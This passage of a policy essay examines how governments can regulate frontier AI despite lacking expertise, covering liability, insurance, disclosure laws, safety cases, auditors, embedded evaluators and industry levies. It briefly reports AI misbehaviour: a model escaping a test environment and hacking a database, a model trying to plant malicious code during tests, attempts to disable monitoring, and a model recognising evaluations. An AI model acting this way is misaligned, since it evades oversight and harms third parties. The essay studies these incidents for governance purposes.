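The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one, because it has only $5 billion to lose. Under negligence, it could escape liability by taking reasonable care. If it knew that courts would accept the advanced programme, it would adopt it, since spending $50 million is better than facing an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps in this example only if courts require less care than would be ideal, and they need considerable expertise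 to know how much less.

The problem is smaller for a richer company. A company facing the same choices with more than $37.5 billion in assets would adopt the comprehensive programme under strict liability. The leading developers are now worth far more than that, so liability could deter them from causing some very large harms. But a developer's value might collapse after a catastrophe, and some catastrophes would cost more than any company could pay. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

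Liability can also make a company more reckless once it is in trouble. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the courts to rule. Since it expects to lose everything anyway, it might gamble on building a more powerful model to earn enough to survive.

A developer may also be too optimistic. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release powerful models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of damages does not deter a company that expects no harm. A safety rule applies to every company, whatever it believes about its own models.

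Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with harms for which no court would award damages. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI then rushes to stay ahead, and an OpenAI system causes a disaster. A court could hardly make Meta pay, even though publishing the model contributed to the disaster. Weil therefore thinks direct regulation of open models may be justified. A catastrophe might also be so severe that no functioning court remained to hear the case.

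### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would do more harm than any company could pay for, so Weil proposes charging companies for the risk when a smaller accident shows that one could have happened. The victims of the smaller accident would receive punitive damages, paid on top of compensation for their own losses. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the 100 victims, giving each another $20 million.

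Nearly all of this award depends on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that put the chance at 0.02% would award $200 million in punitive damages, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil acknowledges the difficulty but replies that regulators need a similar estimate, and need it before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a fair objection to rules whose costs and benefits are close, but it applies less to cheap precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, which are worth requiring across a wide range of estimates.

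The award would also have to be larger if most dangerous systems never led to a lawsuit. If only one in ten led to one, Shavell's rule for adjusting damages would raise the $2 billion to $20 billion, which some companies could not pay.

American law would need to change as well. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which a victim could seldom prove against an AI developer. Weil points out that legislators or state courts could relax this requirement. But the award in the example is 200 times the victims' losses. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the losses would be constitutional, and a state legislature could not overrule that.

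Weil's proposal works only if smaller accidents come before catastrophes, and some smaller accidents have already happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. The hacked company could have sued, and under Weil's rule a jury might have made OpenAI pay for the worse harm that the escape had risked. Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code during UK AISI's tests but did no known harm, so nobody could have sued for damages. A regulator with legal powers could still have responded.

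### Whether insurers know more than regulators

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release its model. Developers would therefore start paying for the risk at release, and someone more cautious would have a say in whether to release the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) adds that insurance probably will not work without liability, because companies would not bear the cost of the harm they cause.

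The insurer would then need to know how dangerous the model was. No law limits what the insurer can pay specialists, which gives it a clear advantage over an agency such as CAISI, but it might not hire them.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. Cyber insurers had little data, because companies had no duty to report most attacks. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. After ransomware claims surprised them in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums. Customers and brokers also pressed them for less intrusive checks. Schwarcz and Wolff think most insurers are unlikely to have the experts they need for AI. They acknowledge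 that regulators have many of the same problems, but a regulator can at least order companies to report incidents.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He works for a company that insures AI, but finished the research before joining it. He notes that cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and now agree on some basic requirements. Even crude premiums would rise as a company used its models more widely, which would discourage excessive risk, but they would not reward careful companies over careless ones.

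Trout's best evidence that insurers can know more than a government comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000 years. If that report was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, its figure was for core meltdowns, which are rarer than the accidents that worry insurers, so the comparison may overstate the insurers' advantage. Even so, the insurers' success shows that people who stand to lose money can make useful estimates with very little data.

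Trout agrees that insurers are not yet willing to cover AI catastrophes. OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for lawsuits over much smaller harms. If a government made insurance compulsory now, large companies such as Google could insure themselves through subsidiaries, while smaller developers might have to stop releasing models. A developer's subsidiary would also provide little independent oversight. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that AI companies would own jointly. It could draw on the companies' experts, and no single company would control it, but together they would still own the body that checks them.

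There is little reason now to think insurers understand frontier AI better than the best government testers. They might come to know more if they had to pay for catastrophes, but someone would first have to persuade or force them to offer such coverage.

### Waiting, building an agency or making developers prove safety

People who accept that regulators know less than developers have drawn other conclusions besides liability. Each needs a further assumption.

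#### Waiting

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI because norms are still forming. According to Weil, Frazier also doubts that judges and state governments have the technical expertise to enforce liability consistently, and fears that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. In 2025, he supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

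Weil replies that strict liability gives companies the same simple incentive everywhere, because it sets no list of precautions that could vary between states. Frazier's worry about judges' expertise likewise applies more to negligence than to strict liability. Weil also objects that a moratorium would remove state rules without replacing them, because Congress rarely passes technology laws.

Waiting makes sense only if people will learn about the risks before serious harm occurs, and that may require a law. A government can require companies to report information before it knows which precautions to require. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the United States could have begun requiring companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier, but regulators assumed that insurers and other private companies would collect the data. For this reason, Schwarcz and Wolff support California's SB 53, a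 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report on their risks and safeguards.

#### Building an agency

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress should create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. They criticise the government for relying on laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

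Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that the industry could regulate itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. They point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency, the SEC, supervises it. A version for AI would need a similar agency to supervise it, so the government would still need expertise.

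This conclusion assumes that Congress can staff the agency and that politicians will listen to it. Exempting the agency from federal pay limits would help with recruitment and cost little by government standards. Its broad range of responsibilities could also make recruitment somewhat easier, since much of the work on competition and data protection needs lawyers and economists more than people who can test a frontier model. But CAISI's experience shows that senior officials can ignore the experts they already have.

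#### Making developers prove safety

A government could also put the burden of proof on developers by requiring them to show that a model is safe enough before they release it, as American drug companies already must for new medicines. Weil's insurance requirement would be similar, but developers would have to convince an insurer instead of a regulator. Ramakrishnan's stronger malfunction rule also shifts the burden to the developer, but only after a model has caused harm.

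In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), Renee Henson favours strict liability partly because AI's creators admit that even they do not know what it can do. This uncertainty might count against developers, because the law has to assign a risk to someone even when nobody knows how large it is, and the company that chose to create the risk is an obvious candidate.

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe assumes that delaying a safe model does less harm than releasing a dangerous one. This is more plausible for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon than for one that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, and the same model might do both. Someone must also be able to judge the developer's evidence. This may take less knowledge than writing detailed safety rules, because the developer does most of the work, but a reviewer still has to notice which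 tests are missing.

The standard of proof also matters. Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, were inconclusive, partly because the model often recognised them as tests. If the law had required strong evidence that Astra would behave as its developers intended, OpenAI could not have relied on those results. Until someone finds a better test, such a strict rule could amount to a ban on the most capable models.

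## Ways to obtain expertise without hiring it

An agency that cannot hire a company's specialists can still borrow experts, license private auditors or order the company to hand over documents. Most of these methods avoid government pay limits, but the agency still needs some skilled staff to judge whether the borrowed experts are right. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and learned too little about software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

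| Method | What the agency gains | What happens to the pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Facts about the product | It still applies to the people who must interpret them |
| Safety cases | Facts arranged into an argument | It matters less if checking takes fewer specialists |
| Licensed private auditors | Skill in testing | Auditors can pay more, but recruit from the same small pool |
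| Evaluators inside companies | Facts about the product and skill in testing | The same as for auditors |
| Secondments | Skill in building and testing | It disappears if the home employer pays |
| A national laboratory | Skill in testing, and new research | It shrinks if the government provides enough money |
| Levies on industry | Money for staff | It remains unless the pay limit also changes |
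| AI tools | Cheap help with routine checks | It disappears |

### Disclosure laws and incident reports

California's disclosure law for frontier developers, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

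The laws also require companies to report serious incidents. California gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Reporting rules give regulators facts about a product, and can cover models that outsiders have never seen. California, for example, requires large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and the fines may be too small to worry it much. Illinois charges up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

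The agency also has to understand the reports it receives. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. An official who normally plans for floods may not know whether it is alarming that a model tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information cannot solve this problem, because many important details are confidential and take expert judgement to interpret.

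In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that a government develop that judgement by requiring developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested the models and what they knew about the risks, but a model would not have to meet any safety standard to be registered. Officials who read every developer's disclosures would learn where the technology was heading and could later become the core of a regulatory agency. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, so the government could stop most sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

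Hadfield would start with disclosure because AI is unusually hard to study from outside. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart and use published engineering to predict how it will behave, but it cannot do the same with a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Registration would supply many of the missing facts, but the registry would still need specialists to interpret them, so it would face the pay gap when recruiting.

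### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to write it, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Britain extended this approach to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator of each platform now has to identify its main hazards and explain how it controls them, because no regulator could write detailed rules to suit every platform.

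A safety case for an AI model might claim that the model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its safeguards block dangerous requests. The developer designs the tests, runs them and explains why the results are convincing. The reviewer has to understand the argument and check whether any step fails. This may take less skill than building the case, much as following a mathematical proof usually takes less skill than devising it.

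METR (2026) published a review of this kind in May. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could create some of the same danger by speeding up AI research considerably before automating it completely.

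A competent statistician could have spotted the small sample and the missing answer without knowing how to train a model, but noticing the danger that Anthropic had left out took knowledge of AI research. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone. A reviewer with less expertise could therefore have shown that the argument was weak, but might not have known whether the model was safe.

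Reviewers also have to take the job seriously. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. A public inquiry later found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports. Anyone who read them could have seen they were unfinished. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for decades.

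Safety cases may suit the EU AI Office because they should reduce the number of specialists it needs. Companies that have signed the EU's code must send the office a report on each of their most capable models, arguing that the model's risks are acceptable. A few good reviewers could check these reports, though they would need to run some of their own tests when a company's evidence was weak.

### Licensed auditors and regulatory markets

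A government could instead license or recognise private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to audit AI developers. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes a market of IVOs. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a low risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. Several IVOs would compete for licences by showing that their methods could measure those outcomes. The IVOs would design and run the tests, and the government could withdraw a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods went out of date.

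Hadfield and Freedman, like Scherer, would leave elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs, so he has a reason to favour them.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system in which developers that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. An Ohio bill offers weaker protection. According to Hadfield and Freedman, a court would presume that a developer verified by a licensed independent verification organization had taken reasonable care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise.

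If developers can choose among competing auditors, they may prefer the most lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and Hadfield and Freedman rely on the government's power to withdraw licences. But officials can act only if they recognise that an independent verification organisation's (IVO's) tests have become too easy or out of date, and that takes much of the expertise the IVOs were meant to provide.

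#### What American lawmakers have proposed

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes this law and two more demanding proposals.

| Law or bill | Position in November 2026 | What outside auditors would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In law; audits start in 2028 | Every year, whether the developer complies with the law and its own safety framework |
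| Massachusetts' Mass Wins Act | Under negotiation in the state legislature | Compliance every year, and catastrophic risks about every four months |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced, but unlikely to pass before the new Congress | Whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough |

An Illinois auditor mainly has to compare what a company promised with what it did. This resembles an ordinary compliance audit, although the law also requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Under the Massachusetts bill, auditors would have to judge how dangerous the models were, and would have access to them before release and the power to question the companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying solely on companies' own documents. New York's legislature also tried to require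 audits in 2025, but dropped the requirement before the governor signed its law.

#### Whether auditors can find the staff

Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for a system as strict as Massachusetts'. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing very intensive but thought the difficulty could be overcome.

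In November 2026, Apollo Research began sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. If developers were evaluated for risk every four months, and each evaluation occupied a team that size throughout, ten developers would need about 60 specialists working full-time year-round. That is probably twice CAISI's staff, but fewer than UK AISI already employs. It therefore seems that a few years of training and decent pay could reduce the shortage, provided that only a handful of developers need the most demanding audits.

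Private auditors can set their own salaries, and some are well funded. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times CAISI's 2026 funding, although the commitments may cover several years. But a non-profit cannot offer shares that might rise tenfold, and a for-profit auditor would have to cover high salaries through its fees.

Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough IVOs. The government would therefore need its own experts during that period.

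#### Who pays the auditor

The Illinois law makes developers hire their own auditors. An auditor would therefore know that a harsh report might lose it next year's contract.

The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

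An AI law could copy this by collecting fees from developers and letting the government choose the auditors. Repeating the tests would be harder. Two engineers who measure the same chimney correctly should get similar results, but two AI auditors may disagree because nobody has settled how to measure the risk. The government would need people who could tell whether the auditors honestly disagreed or one had been lenient.

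### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but is based inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch some of the worst risks. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months. The danger may also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

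In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment, and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see that information and report their conclusions. The company also accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

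EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but can remove information in categories agreed beforehand and decides what belongs in them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

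The arrangement narrows the gap between the company and METR, but regulators and the public still have to trust METR. Anthropic compares the arrangement to having examiners work inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that has legal powers over the bank, and they can tell the regulator what they learn.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. In a field this small, any group of qualified evaluators would probably have similar ties. METR's blunt review of Anthropic's survey is some evidence that these ties do not prevent criticism, though METR still accepted the company's conclusion.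 Nobody has yet seen what would happen if an embedded team told a company to stop using a valuable model.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company gives each organisation only the access it considers necessary for a particular assessment. One of them, Apollo, will examine four claims much like those in a safety case, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that OpenAI could detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers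 if OpenAI refuses.

Even so, evaluators have more freedom than they used to. In *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, METR asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude audits, because it lacked the necessary access and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. As recently as June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November agreement, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

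Embedded evaluators can supply both facts and skill, which no disclosure law does. They would be more useful to a regulator if the law guaranteed their access and let them report to the regulator in confidence. Anthropic has promised that by 15 December 2026 it will propose how governments could support these evaluators.

### Borrowed staff and a national laboratory

A 1970 US law allows secondments, in which federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and state governments for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. They can stay on their home employer's payroll, and the agency can reimburse some or all of their salary, so the General Schedule does not limit their pay. The law does not cover employees of ordinary companies, so it excludes most people who have trained a frontier model.

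Other countries borrow specialists directly from companies. Von Knebel describes British schemes that place them in government departments, and a Canadian one that aims to recruit 50 outside leaders from technology, finance and other fields. He warns that borrowed experts may increase an agency's dependence on industry if they take their knowledge away when they leave. An agency can reduce this risk by pairing each expert with a permanent employee who learns the work. He also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office. An agency should therefore be wary of letting borrowed staff make decisions about a likely future employer.

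Part-time experts can advise an agency without giving up their main jobs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses panels of outside doctors and statisticians to examine difficult drug applications. University researchers could advise on AI in the same way, although few have studied the internals of a recent frontier model. An advisory panel costs little, but companies may dominate it. Von Knebel notes that only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI guidelines were ethicists, and that the group dropped its proposed ethical red lines for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

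The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory as a permanent source of expertise outside the civil service. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, in which a university or other contractor does long-term research for a government department. The California Institute of Technology runs one such centre, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Because the staff work for the contractor, the civil service pay scale does not apply to them. The government limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse, but the limit was about $650,000 in 2024, more than three times the General Schedule cap.

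The think tank suggests starting the laboratory with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which also has to cover buildings and equipment. To match AI companies' salaries, a laboratory with that budget would have to employ fewer people or get more money.

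The laboratory could offer researchers the freedom to study basic questions and publish the answers, which companies often do not. But recent centres have taken 12 to 18 months to set up, and in that time OpenAI and Anthropic would probably release several new models. Federal rules also require a department that sponsors such a centre to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants an expanded CAISI to oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it.

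### Charging the industry

A levy makes companies pay for the agency that regulates them. American drug companies have paid one since 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge them for reviewing new medicines. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a typical application with clinical data, and industry fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would review applications.

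In 2002, Congress's auditor, GAO, reported that the fees had allowed the FDA to increase its number of drug reviewers by 77% in eight years. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But reviewers were more likely to quit than comparable scientists at other federal agencies, partly because of the pressure to meet deadlines.

Critics worry that an agency paid by an industry will come to serve it. Von Knebel links the fees to an increase in the number of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons after approval. GAO found only a small increase in the share of drugs withdrawn, which might have been due to chance. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2008. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. This counts against the deadlines more than the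 fees, because Congress could charge companies without promising them a quick decision.

An agency funded by a levy still needs legal authority to pay specialists more. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2016, allowing it to pay some scientific staff up to the president's salary, $400,000. A similar pair of laws, one for the levy and one for pay, would suit AI because there are few developers and they are rich. Fifty specialists at $450,000 each would cost $22.5 million a year. If a dozen companies shared this equally, each would pay about $1.9 million, less than Anthropic spends on two average employees.

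Illinois has adopted a small version of industry funding, which lets its emergency management agency divide the cost of running the new law among large frontier developers. The developers cannot avoid the fee by switching to a friendlier regulator, as American lenders that paid fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision could.

### AI tools as the agency's experts

An agency might need fewer specialists if AI could do some of their work. Agencies can rent a public model on the same terms as anyone else, so the pay gap doesn't apply. A model could read thousands of pages of disclosures, repeat a developer's calculations or look for promises that a company had dropped without announcing it. It might well have spotted the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no".

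Judging whether a safety plan is good is harder. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so even the best model might be little better than chance at this task.

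Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, scored below chance. Agencies therefore cannot assume a model that excels at mathematics and programming can also identify which safety research is credible. The test did not cover simpler tasks, such as finding an error in a safety case, and models may be much better at those.

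An agency that relied on AI reviewers would also have to trust the companies it regulates, because they make the best models. A model might unintentionally favour its own developer's arguments. Using several companies' models, including open-weight models, would help unless they all shared the same blind spot. Someone at the agency would still have to check a sample of the answers.

### What the aviation regulator missed in the Boeing 737 MAX

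The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA once chose and directly supervised these employees at Boeing, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them. During the certification of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

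The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could do this repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor.

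The safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the smaller figure. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. The training officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had also taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot judged could be catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but nobody told the agency.

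In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed the same way in March 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

The way the FAA delegated its work explains the 737 MAX crashes better than its funding does. The agency employed people who understood flight controls, but it had handed the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing while Boeing was still changing the software. No one at the agency was responsible for putting together what different officials knew. Von Knebel partly blames the FAA's growing dependence on manufacturers' fees, but taxes on air travel and money from Congress pay for most of the agency's work.

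More expertise would not have solved everything. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. Hiring experts does little good if they are then overruled, as CAISI's staff also were.

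In December 2020, Congress tightened the system without abolishing it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and to report later changes to them. The FAA must review new or unusual features whose failure could be catastrophic before it delegates their approval. It must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and can penalise managers who pressure them. Congress authorised more money to recruit engineers and specialists in software and human behaviour.

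Delegation remained risky. An expert panel set up by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them through their pay.

### How much skill an agency has to keep

Britain's nuclear regulator expects companies that contract out technical work to remain "intelligent customers", which means keeping enough knowledge to specify what they need, supervise the contractor and tell whether the result is good. An agency that borrows AI expertise needs the same ability. Someone on its staff has to notice when a safety case omits an important danger or when a private auditor's tests are too easy, even if nobody there knows how to train a frontier model.

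The FAA's experience suggests that an agency should keep some work in-house. Its staff should examine anything new and dangerous before delegating its review, and companies should tell them immediately about any changes to it. Staff should also repeat a sample of the outsiders' tests, as the independent engineers did in Gujarat. Almost every important feature of frontier AI is new, so an AI regulator could safely delegate less than an aviation regulator can.

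These jobs need only a small team. METR and Apollo each assigned six people to one company. Assigning six to each of the five leading developers would take 30 people, about as many as CAISI probably employs now. Paying each of them $450,000 a year would cost $13.5 million. That is most of CAISI's 2026 funding, but the industry could easily pay it through a levy.

An agency that borrows expertise needs fewer specialists of its own, but it becomes more important that they are very good. Ordinary inspectors could check whether companies had filed their reports on time, but disputing the findings of the best researchers at METR or OpenAI would require people of similar ability, who can earn several times the federal pay cap elsewhere.
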